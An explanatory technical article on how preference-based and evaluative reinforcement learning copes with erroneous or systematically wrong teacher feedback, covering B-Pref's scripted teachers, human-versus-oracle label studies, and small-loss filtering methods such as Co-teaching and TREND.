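# Filtering unreliable feedback from human and scripted teachers, and detecting a teacher who is systematically wrong

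## How a machine learns from a teacher, and how the teacher can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. This requires a reward function, a formula that calculates the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. An engineer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that captures the goal only roughly tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

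One way around the difficulty is to replace the formula with a teacher who watches the learner and judges what it does. The teacher may be a person or another model, but in most experiments it is a scripted teacher, a program that answers using a reward or an expert policy hidden from the learner. Human teachers get tired, misread what they see and sometimes misunderstand the task, and experimenters deliberately build similar faults into scripted teachers. Because the teacher's answers replace the formula, the learner has nothing obvious to check them against.

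### Verdicts and comparisons

A dog owner who gives the dog a treat when it sits and scolds it when it jumps on the sofa is giving evaluative feedback, a judgement of a single action as good or bad. In TAMER, a framework introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the learner builds a model of the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. COACH, an algorithm from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), instead treats each judgement as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the learner's current behaviour.

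MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The trainers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the last of three runs, every dog took the same safe detour. Trainers whose dog had earlier gone straight through the green squares gave the first step of that detour a median rating of 24, while trainers whose dog had earlier taken the best route gave the same step −18. Neither group had made a mistake, since one saw an improvement and the other a decline. But many methods for finding bad feedback assume that each action in each situation has a single correct verdict, as Li, Das and Taylor (2024) do explicitly in *CANDERE-COACH*. A person who grades on improvement will violate that assumption while teaching sensibly.

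Preferences are the other common form of feedback. An optician collects preferences by switching between two lenses and asking which is clearer. The patient can answer at once but would struggle to put a number on the sharpness of either lens. In machine learning, the teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour, known as segments, and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

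### From comparisons to a reward model

A few hundred comparisons cannot guide a learner through millions of steps, so the usual method first trains a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score $\hat r(s,a)$ to every action $a$ in every situation $s$. The learner then maximises that score. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, follow the standard recipe for connecting scores to preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. For two segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, it gives the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ as

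$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}.$$

Each sum is the total score for one segment, and the prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the sums are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring segment to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate who will win.

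Training then adjusts the network until its predictions match the teacher's answers as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labels collected so far:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big[\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\,\Big].$$

The label $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, $(0,1)$ if the teacher preferred $\sigma^1$, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. Suppose the model gives $\sigma^1$ a 95% chance. The loss is about 0.05 if the teacher chooses $\sigma^1$ and about 3.00, nearly sixty times as much, if the teacher chooses $\sigma^0$. A mistaken answer to an easy question therefore causes a large update to the network in the wrong direction. The high loss is also evidence of a mistake. Small-loss selection uses this evidence by trusting the labels that a network already predicts well and setting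 the others aside.

Christiano and colleagues built an allowance for human error into the formula. They assumed that people answer at random in 10% of cases, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and caps the loss from any single label at about 3. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even when one clip is plainly better, whereas the unmodified formula assigns almost no probability to errors on such pairs. The allowance reduces the effect of occasional mistakes but doesn't help the learner identify which answers were mistaken.

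### The loop, and how errors compound in it

Several of the later filtering methods build on an algorithm called PEBBLE. The learner first explores without a teacher, favoring situations unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips contain something worth comparing. After that, the algorithm runs in a cycle.

1. The learner acts and stores its experience.
2. At regular intervals the program picks pairs of segments from that experience and asks the teacher to compare them, by default choosing pairs on which the reward model is close to undecided.
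3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.
4. The program rewrites the scores of all stored experience with the updated reward model, and the learner improves its behaviour against those scores.
5. The learner acts again, and new behaviour supplies the next questions.

Lee and colleagues found that 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher that never erred were enough for PEBBLE to match a learner given the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks.

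Errors do more damage in this cycle than in ordinary supervised learning, where a wrong label is one bad item in a fixed dataset. Here a wrong label changes the reward model, which changes the learner's behaviour, which determines what the teacher judges next. If a teacher mistakenly prefers a few clips of stumbling to clips of steady walking early in training, the learner stumbles more. The next questions then compare one stumble with another, and the teacher no longer sees the steady walking that could have corrected the reward model.

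On Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model before the learner began to optimise against it, to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy based on an untrained predictor". They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. The labels were correct, but the reward model failed because it had not been trained on comparisons of the behaviour the learner later produced. Training can therefore go wrong even without a faulty teacher.

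*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that when some preference labels are wrong, the reward model trained on them gives the learner biased estimates of future reward, which can wipe out what it gained from early exploration. Filtering errors also compound, because a filter that discards correct labels leaves a worse reward model, which then does the filtering in the next round. Standard methods for noisy labels also assume that the data come from one stable source, but here the learner keeps changing the data as it improves.

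### Three ways of being wrong

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) describe a fallible teacher by a noise function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the teacher gives the opposite of the correct answer when comparing two stretches of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$.

If $N$ is the same for every pair, the errors are uniform noise. A person who occasionally hits the wrong key, regardless of what is on the screen, makes errors of this kind. So does one of the scripted teachers that *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides for testing preference-based methods.

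Feature-dependent noise arises when $N$ varies with what the teacher is looking at. Li, Kethireddy and Das give two examples: a pair of clips the teacher can hardly tell apart, and a pair in which the decisive detail, a football, is barely visible. Such a teacher may be almost perfect on easy pairs but little better than chance on hard ones, or worse than chance if missing a detail consistently leads the teacher to the wrong choice.

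A systematically wrong teacher errs by a consistent rule. In the extreme case, $N$ equals 1 everywhere and every answer is the reverse of the correct one, as when someone has confused the "better" and "worse" buttons or wants the learner to fail. A milder case is a teacher who always favours the faster of two walks when the task calls for the steadier. Complete reversal fits the definition of uniform noise, since $N$ is constant, but collecting more data then leads the learner towards the wrong answer instead of the right one.

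### What more data can and cannot repair

The difference comes down to majority voting on a single question. Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. With an odd number $n$ of answers, the majority is correct with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Number of answers | Majority correct if each answer is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each answer is right 40% of the time |
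|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The majority answer from many teachers is very reliable if each teacher is right slightly more often than not, but it is just as reliably wrong if each is right slightly less often than not. In the second case, the majority of 101 teachers is wrong about 98% of the time. The number of answers needed depends heavily on how far each answer's chance of being right is from one half. If that chance is 90%, the majority of three answers is right in 97% of cases.

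Philosophers and political scientists study such results as jury theorems. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) stress that crowds tend to decide well only "in suitable circumstances". The calculation above assumes that the answers are independent. If everyone copies the first of the 101 people, the majority is right 60% of the time, and adding more copiers doesn't change that. One person who answers the same question 101 times, misreading the clip the same way each time, adds no more information than a single answer.

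A learner rarely asks the same question twice, but its reward model must fit one set of scores to many comparisons of similar behaviour, so these comparisons act roughly as repeated votes. For evaluative feedback, let a verdict be +1 for good and −1 for bad, and let the teacher's error rate be $\varepsilon$. The average verdict on a good action is then $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. At an error rate of 10%, the learner still receives 0.8 of the full signal, but at 40% it receives only 0.2, and at 50% it receives none. At 60% the average is −0.2, so each additional verdict pushes the learner, on average, away from the good action. A teacher who is always wrong gives an average of −1, which is as strong as a perfect teacher's signal but has the opposite sign.

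Li and colleagues make the same point in the CANDERE-COACH paper. By the law of large numbers, they argue, a learner with unlimited feedback eventually finds the right behaviour as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. They tested Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, on the task of balancing a rod on a moving cart. With unlimited feedback it still learned when 40% of the labels were wrong, although more noise generally meant lower reward or slower learning. But people's time is limited, and at a 40% error rate the labels may run out long before the learner has enough correct ones to outweigh the errors. When fewer than half the labels are wrong, a filter is therefore useful largely because it reduces the amount of feedback needed.

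The overall error rate can also mislead. A teacher might err on 5% of ordinary pairs but on 70% of pairs where the right answer depends on a hidden detail. If those pairs make up a tenth of the questions, the overall error rate is 11.5%, which looks harmless. More answers will correct the machine's mistakes on ordinary pairs but reinforce its wrong judgement wherever the hidden detail matters. The threshold of one half applies to each type of question separately, so feature-dependent noise can do lasting harm at an average rate that would be tolerable if the noise were uniform.

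Protecting a learner from its teacher requires identifying both wrong labels and teachers who are usually wrong. If most of a teacher's answers to similar questions are correct, they form a pattern, and a filter can look for labels that break it. But when a teacher is wrong more often than not, the false answers form the pattern, so a filter that uses only those labels will tend to discard the true ones. To detect this problem, the learner needs outside evidence, which is information about the task from a source other than the suspected teacher, such as a reward supplied by the task itself or other teachers' answers.

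## Scripted teachers with built-in errors: the B-Pref benchmark

To test a filter for bad labels, an experimenter has to know which labels are bad. This is rarely possible with human teachers, because nobody can directly observe a person's reward function. With a scripted teacher, every question has a known correct answer, and the experimenter decides how often and in what way the program departs from it. Many later studies take their scripted teachers from B-Pref, a benchmark Lee and colleagues released in 2021.

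### Why researchers use programs instead of people

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues say that research on learning from human feedback so often uses synthetic feedback because user studies are costly and complex. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) needed about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people to teach a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. The main comparison in B-Pref covers two learning algorithms, six teachers and four tasks, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 480 training runs. Each run needs hundreds or thousands of answers. A scripted teacher supplies these answers instantly, and another laboratory can run exactly the same teacher.

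Because the true reward is known, experimenters can also measure how well the learner performs. On walking tasks, Lee and colleagues divide the true reward that the learner earns by what an ordinary reinforcement learner earns when it trains on the true reward directly. A score of 1 means that the learner did as well with preferences as the ordinary learner did with the true reward.

The drawback is that the reward function defines which answer is correct. A script can't detect that a high-scoring walk looks wrong, and it makes only the mistakes programmed into it.

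### One program, six teachers

Earlier experiments mostly used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues thought this was unrealistic and wrote a program with five adjustable settings. Given two segments of $H$ steps each, the program works as follows.

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the program discards the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it answers with a tie, $(0.5,0.5)$.
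3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the probability below.
4. It reverses that preference with probability $\epsilon$.

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^j,a_t^j)\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the true reward $r$ in place of the learned score and two extra settings. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the program picks the better segment. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ it always picks the segment with the higher sum. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, all steps count equally, and when it is below 1, earlier steps count for less.

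The oracle, the teacher that never errs, has $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at 0. Each of the other five teachers changes one of these settings. In an example with two three-step segments, segment A earns rewards of 5, 1 and 1, a total of 7, and segment B earns 1, 1 and 3, a total of 5.

| Teacher | Setting changed | Answer when comparing A with B |
|---|---|---|
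| Oracle | none | always A |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | A 88% of the time, B 12% |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | A, or no answer if the threshold is above 7 |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | A, or a tie if the threshold is above 2 |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | always A (5.95 against 4.71) |

The stochastic and mistake teachers have similar error rates on this pair but not on others. If the totals differed by only 0.1, the stochastic teacher would be wrong 48% of the time, and if they differed by 5, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Its errors are uniform noise, while the stochastic teacher's are feature-dependent. Li, Kethireddy and Das later built a wider range of teachers with feature-dependent errors.

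The skip and equal teachers need thresholds that suit the task, since one environment may hand out rewards a hundred times larger than another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the threshold to the learner's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T}\, R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the learner's average reward per episode. If a robot earns 400 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment earns 20 on average and the threshold is 2. The skip teacher then refuses to compare two segments that both earn less than 2, and the equal teacher declares a tie when they differ by less than 2. As the robot improves, both teachers become more demanding.

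### How a short memory produces a consistent error

The myopic teacher simulates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With B-Pref's setting of $\gamma = 0.9$, it still gets the three-step example right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it weights the steps 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Segment A is then worth $5(0.25) + 1(0.5) + 1(1) = 2.75$ and segment B is worth $1(0.25) + 1(0.5) + 3(1) = 3.75$, so the teacher wrongly prefers B. For this pair, the preference switches to B once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.71.

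The error is deterministic, so the teacher makes it on every pair in which the better segment starts well and finishes weakly. Collecting more such comparisons teaches the reward model that strong starts are worth little.

A setting of 0.9 heavily discounts early steps on segments of realistic length. In B-Pref's walking tasks, which use 50 steps, the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last, and the final ten carry about 65% of the total. Suppose one robot walks well for 40 steps, earning a reward of 1 for each, and then earns nothing for the last ten. Another earns nothing for 40 steps and then 1 for each of the last ten. The oracle prefers the first robot by 40 to 10, but the myopic teacher prefers the second by 6.5 to 3.4.

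The harm a myopic teacher does depends on the behaviour in the clips. If a robot keeps a steady gait, the end of a clip resembles the rest, so the myopic teacher usually agrees with the oracle. Its error rate could be low for most of training and much higher on clips in which the robot falls or recovers.

### What happened when one label in ten was wrong

Lee and colleagues tested their teachers on two walking tasks, one with a two-legged robot and one with a four-legged robot, and on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They trained the learners with either PEBBLE or PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. They dropped the best and worst quarter of the ten runs and averaged the rest, so that a few lucky or unlucky runs would not distort the result.

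Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often performed poorly with the stochastic teacher and the mistake teacher, which reversed 10% of its answers. These results date from 2021, before the development of the filters designed to deal with such labels.

An error rate of 10% still leaves the learner with 80% of the signal on average, so the size of the damage needs explaining. Lee and colleagues don't trace its cause. One likely factor is the small number of labels. A budget of 1,000 comparisons contains about 100 reversed ones, and a neural network that trains on the same set repeatedly can learn to reproduce them. The choice of questions may also contribute. On the four-legged robot, picking pairs on which the reward model was uncertain led to the best behaviour, but it also drew more ties from the equal teacher than other methods did. Such pairs therefore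 tend to be close in reward, which is where the stochastic teacher is least reliable.

They also softened the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, to allow for error as Christiano and colleagues had. The gain was marginal on the two-legged robot with the mistake teacher.

On the four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers produced better learners than the oracle did, although the oracle always picks the better segment. This is possibly because the oracle's label doesn't show how much better that segment is. The label is the same whether the two segments earn 20.1 and 20.0 or 20 and 2, so the reward model is trained just as strongly to separate the nearly equal pair, unless a teacher labels that pair a tie.

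B-Pref has gaps that matter for detecting bad teachers. None of its six teachers is set up to be wrong most of the time, though setting $\epsilon$ to 1 in the same program would create one that reverses every answer. Lee and colleagues also studied each fault separately, while a real person might be forgetful, careless and indecisive at once. Later papers sometimes use the same names for different programs. The skip teacher in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discards 10% of pairs at random, whereas B-Pref's discards pairs in which both segments are poor. Random discarding only shrinks the dataset, so results for the two "skip" teachers aren't comparable.

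### The same faults in ratings of single clips

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, adapted the five faulty teachers for users who rate one clip at a time as good or bad. Their scripted users score each clip on three qualities, such as stability, direction and speed, with weights that differ between users. The weighted score $S$ lies between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "good" if $S$ exceeds 0.5. For every label, the program picks one of five faults at random.

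| Fault | What the program does | Milder level | Harsher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | says "good" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(S-0.5)})$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| Myopic | gives earlier steps less weight in the score | 0.9 per step | 0.85 per step |
| Mistake | reverses the verdict | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Skip | drops the label at random | 10% of the time | 25% of the time |
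| Equal | gives a label of 0.5 to a clip near the boundary | within 0.1 | within 0.2 |

The milder level altered 16% of the labels and the harsher level 28%. A reversed label does far more damage than a dropped one, because it trains the learner on the wrong preference instead of just removing one data point.

The stochastic fault is also much more severe here than in B-Pref, although both set $\beta = 1$. $S$ can be at most 0.5 above the boundary, so the scripted user calls even a perfect clip "good" only 62% of the time. In B-Pref, $\beta$ multiplies a difference between totals over many steps, which can be far larger than 1, so the teacher almost never errs on clear pairs. Kim and colleagues added these faults to make their scripted users more realistic, but they collected no labels from people and leave real human preferences to future work.

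### How closely people match the oracle

To compare people with the oracle, Metcalf and colleagues showed each pair of clips to 50 people, who could choose either clip, call it a tie or answer that they couldn't tell. They used the most common answer as the label. In the first round, the clips came from a robot that had not yet learned anything about the task. The crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatches are ties rather than opposite preferences, because the crowd declared ties and the oracle never did.

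Yet after this round, learners trained on the crowd's labels did better than those trained on the oracle's. Relative to a learner trained on the true reward, they scored 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the ties, which would fit the equal teacher's success on B-Pref's four-legged robot.

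The two groups of learners performed almost identically over ten rounds of feedback and diverged only after the last. From then on, the oracle's learners averaged 0.96 for standing, 0.91 for walking and 0.60 for running, compared with 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 for the crowd's. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the robot is close to the target and the remaining differences are small. In one example, a robot that people had taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground.

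The 50 people also agreed with each other more as training went on. Their agreement rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was highest when their learners began to fall behind. In a separate test on first-round labels, Metcalf and colleagues trained learners only on the 100 pairs with the strongest agreement. These learners scored lower than learners trained on randomly chosen pairs for standing (0.55 compared with 0.66) and walking (0.56 compared with 0.87), but slightly higher for running. People can agree because they share a misjudgement, or because the question is too easy to be informative.

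Replacing human teachers with a script can also change which method looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) introduces DPPO and tests it with human and scripted teachers. DPPO and one of the methods compared with it each performed about the same with either teacher, but another method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, even though the scripted labels contained no errors.

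Metcalf and colleagues compared people only with the oracle, so their data don't show whether a stochastic or myopic teacher would match people more closely. Researchers test filters less often with people than with scripted teachers, though Cheng and colleagues did test RIME with non-expert teachers.

### When most human labels contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger disagreement in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They found that human preferences about recordings of a simulated robotic hand handling a pen, one of the Adroit tasks, contradicted the benchmark's own reward 60% of the time in the pen-human dataset and 55% in pen-cloned. They describe the method in one sentence, without giving the number of pairs or explaining how they treated ties.

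Both omissions affect what the figures mean. Someone choosing at random would contradict the reward on about half the pairs. With 100 pairs, they would have about a 3% chance of at least 60 contradictions and about an 18% chance of at least 55, so the lower figure would be hard to distinguish from guessing. If Yang and colleagues counted ties as contradictions, the true share of reversed answers is lower than they report.

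They take the figures as a measure of human error and call the labels exceptionally noisy. To test the effect of such noise, they reversed a growing share of the scripted labels on tasks with a four-legged robot. As the share approached 50%, all the methods they tested got worse and theirs lost most of its lead over DPPO. They conclude that poor labels are the main limit on their method in the pen tasks. But the reversals were random, and carelessness only pushes the rate of contradiction towards 50%. A true rate of 60% would require many people to make the same mistake, for example by misunderstanding what the hand was supposed to do.

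The people may instead have judged correctly by a standard that the reward leaves out. If the reward measures only how close the pen is to a target angle, a viewer might still prefer a clip in which the hand grips the pen securely and is about to turn it over to one in which the pen is nearer the target but slipping. Such labels would consistently contradict the reward but still describe good handling. A filter that worked perfectly by the benchmark's standard would then reverse more than half of the preferences these people were trying to teach.

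The learners' scores don't show which of the two explanations is right. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, and DPPO scored 76 and 75. These scores seem too high for learners given mostly wrong labels. However, the learners trained on recordings, and on the pen tasks Yang and colleagues' method also gave some weight to imitating the recorded behaviour. A learner trained this way can score well while gaining little from the labels.

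Other research does support the idea that people use standards a reward function lacks. The oracle and the usual reward model both assume that a clip is worth the sum of its steps. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) doubted this in *Preference Transformer*, because striking moments weigh heavily in human judgement and early events affect how people see later ones. They built a reward model that accounts for the order of events and learns how much each moment matters. On four tasks in which a simulated ant-like robot navigates a maze, learners trained with this model on human preferences averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for the usual reward model on the same preferences and 59 for learners given the true reward. The human labels evidently contained information that the usual model missed. However, another model with a memory for earlier events averaged only 24, so some of the improvement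 may come from the particular network rather than a better account of human judgement.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about what the learner can do also significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could shift those beliefs. People may prefer that a robot take the long way round a staircase if they think it is clumsy, but prefer the stairs if they think it is agile. B-Pref's teachers don't reproduce this effect, because they only add up rewards.

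Asking the people who labeled the pen pairs to judge the same pairs again would show whether their answers were careless or consistent, and asking for their reasons might reveal what they were looking for. Comparing their labels with the reward can't settle this, because it assumes the reward is right.

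## Networks that choose training data for each other: Co-teaching and TREND

Researchers developed small-loss selection for image classifiers, networks that learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. Large picture collections contain many wrong labels, often because a program copied them from the text around each picture. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trained two networks on faulty labels and used each network's losses to choose training examples for the other. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to preferences, with three reward models arranged in a ring.

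### Why a network learns correct labels first

A large network can eventually reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, but it usually fits the correct ones sooner. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cat pictures, picked at random, are labelled as dogs. The 800 correct labels all push the network towards the same rule, which might link whiskers and pointed ears to "cat". The other 200 pictures also show ordinary cats, so no simple rule sets them apart. The network can fit their labels only by memorising each picture, which takes many more epochs, or passes through the training set.

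Han and colleagues saw both stages when they trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after making half the labels wrong. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test digits rose to a high level, then fell to 66% as the network memorised the wrong labels.

During the first stage, a picture of a cat labeled "dog" has a high loss because the network already predicts "cat", so small-loss selection leaves it out. The method works best if the errors have no pattern. If every ginger cat is labeled "dog", the network can learn to call ginger cats dogs about as quickly as it learns to tell other cats from dogs, and the wrong labels soon have small losses too.

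### How Co-teaching works

Co-teaching uses two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. It repeats three steps on batches of 128 examples.

1. Compute each network's loss on every example in the batch.
2. For each network, select the share $R$ of examples with the smallest losses.
3. Train each network on the other network's selection.

The share falls over the first ten epochs and then stays constant. In epoch $T$, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, it is

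$$R(T) = 1 - \varepsilon \cdot \min\left(\frac{T}{10},\, 1\right).$$

At an error rate of 45%, each network selects about 99 of the 128 examples in epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 onwards. The share starts high because a barely trained network's losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and the network hasn't begun to memorise the wrong labels. It then falls before memorisation begins. The final share, 55%, equals the share of correct labels, which Han and colleagues knew because they had added the errors themselves.

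### Why two networks can do better than one

If a single network filters its own data by the same rule and selects a wrong label, training lowers the loss on that label, which makes the network more likely to select it again. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Han and colleagues compare the network to a student who checks their own exam and misses mistakes that a classmate would spot.

Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so a wrong label with a small loss in one may have a large loss in the other. If the first network selects that label for the second to train on, the correct labels in the selection tend to outweigh it. The second network's loss on the label then stays high, so it doesn't pass the label back to the first.

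Han and colleagues tested this with two kinds of error. In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In pair noise, every error goes to the same neighbouring class, so a mislabelled 3 always becomes a 4. Pair noise at 45% is much harder to filter than symmetric noise at 50%. With ten classes, symmetric noise leaves half of the 3s with the right label and only about 6% with any particular wrong one, whereas pair noise leaves 55% labelled 3 and 45% labelled 4. Errors in preference labels resemble pair noise because, apart from ties, a comparison has only one wrong answer.

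The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For the single filter, Han and colleagues used a version of the earlier method MentorNet in which one network selects examples by its own losses.

| Pictures and errors | No filter | One network filtering for itself | Co-teaching |
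|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 39.0% | 41.4% |

Under symmetric noise, most of the improvement comes from small-loss selection, and the second network adds only one to three points. Under pair noise, the second network adds 14 points on CIFAR-10, but neither filter helps much on CIFAR-100.

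Co-teaching wasn't the best method when errors were rare. With 20% symmetric noise, F-correction beat it on all three datasets, by 62% to 54% on CIFAR-100. F-correction estimates how often each class is mistaken for each of the others and adjusts the network's training accordingly. But with 45% pair noise, F-correction's accuracy on MNIST fell to 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the network had learned the wrong labels as if they were correct.

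A pair of networks also loses its advantage if the two become alike, because the second then misses the same bad labels as the first. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on MNIST and measured how much their predictions differed. Under Co-teaching, the difference shrank steadily until the pair worked much like a single network filtering its own training data.

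Later pair methods tried to correct this and other weaknesses. Yu and colleagues' Co-teaching+ ignores examples on which the networks predict the same class and exchanges small-loss selections from the remainder. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, it scored 41% under 50% symmetric noise, against 37% for Co-teaching. Under 45% pair noise, neither method did much better than an unfiltered network, which scored 26.1%. Co-teaching scored 27.4% and Co-teaching+ 26.5%. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) removed the need to fix the kept share in advance. It looks for a low-loss and a high-loss cluster in each network's losses and estimates the probability that each label is correct. The other network trains on the labels that are probably correct, and on the remaining pictures with labels guessed from both networks' predictions. When errors follow a pattern, such as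 labelling deer as horses, the networks fit the wrong labels within the first few epochs. Most losses then fall close to zero, which makes the clusters hard to separate, so DivideMix penalises overconfident predictions during this early stage.

### TREND: a ring of three reward models

PEBBLE already trains three reward models and combines their scores to make learning more stable. Huang and colleagues kept the three models and also made them filter labels for one another. Model A selects comparisons for model B, B selects for C, and C selects for A. From a batch $\mathcal{D}$, model B trains on

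$$\mathcal{D}_{B \leftarrow A} = \underset{\bar{\mathcal{D}} \subseteq \mathcal{D},\; |\bar{\mathcal{D}}| \ge \kappa |\mathcal{D}|}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}_A(\bar{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_A$ is model A's average cross-entropy loss on a set of comparisons and $\kappa$ is the kept share. In words, B trains on the comparisons whose labels A predicts best. Huang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.6, so each model passes on six comparisons in every ten. To stop the models from growing alike, they gave them different starting weights and showed them the data in different orders.

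The table shows one exchange with invented losses. The teacher answered ten comparisons, the first six correctly and the last four wrongly. Each column gives one model's losses, with the six smallest in bold. The model passes on the labels for those six comparisons.

| Comparison | Teacher's answer | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | **0.05** | **0.11** | **0.16** |
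| 2 | right | **0.11** | 0.80 | **0.22** |
| 3 | right | **0.16** | **0.22** | **0.11** |
| 4 | right | **0.22** | **0.05** | **0.29** |
| 5 | right | **0.36** | **0.29** | 0.92 |
| 6 | right | 0.80 | **0.16** | **0.36** |
| 7 | wrong | **0.51** | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 8 | wrong | 1.20 | **0.60** | 1.90 |
| 9 | wrong | 1.61 | 2.30 | **0.43** |
| 10 | wrong | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

Each model passes five correct labels and one wrong one to the next model, so the error rate falls from 40% to 17%. If A trained on its own selection, it would learn from the wrong label on comparison 7, its loss on that label would fall further, and it would select the label again. In the ring, A trains instead on C's selection, which leaves out comparison 7 and includes comparison 6, whose correct label A would have discarded.

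C also gives A the wrong label on comparison 9, which A's own filter would have caught, so A trains on one wrong label with or without the exchange. The exchange helps over many rounds, because the mistake on comparison 7 can return to A only if its loss becomes small in B and then in C, and both currently predict the opposite answer. If all three models had made the same mistake, they would have kept passing it on to each other.

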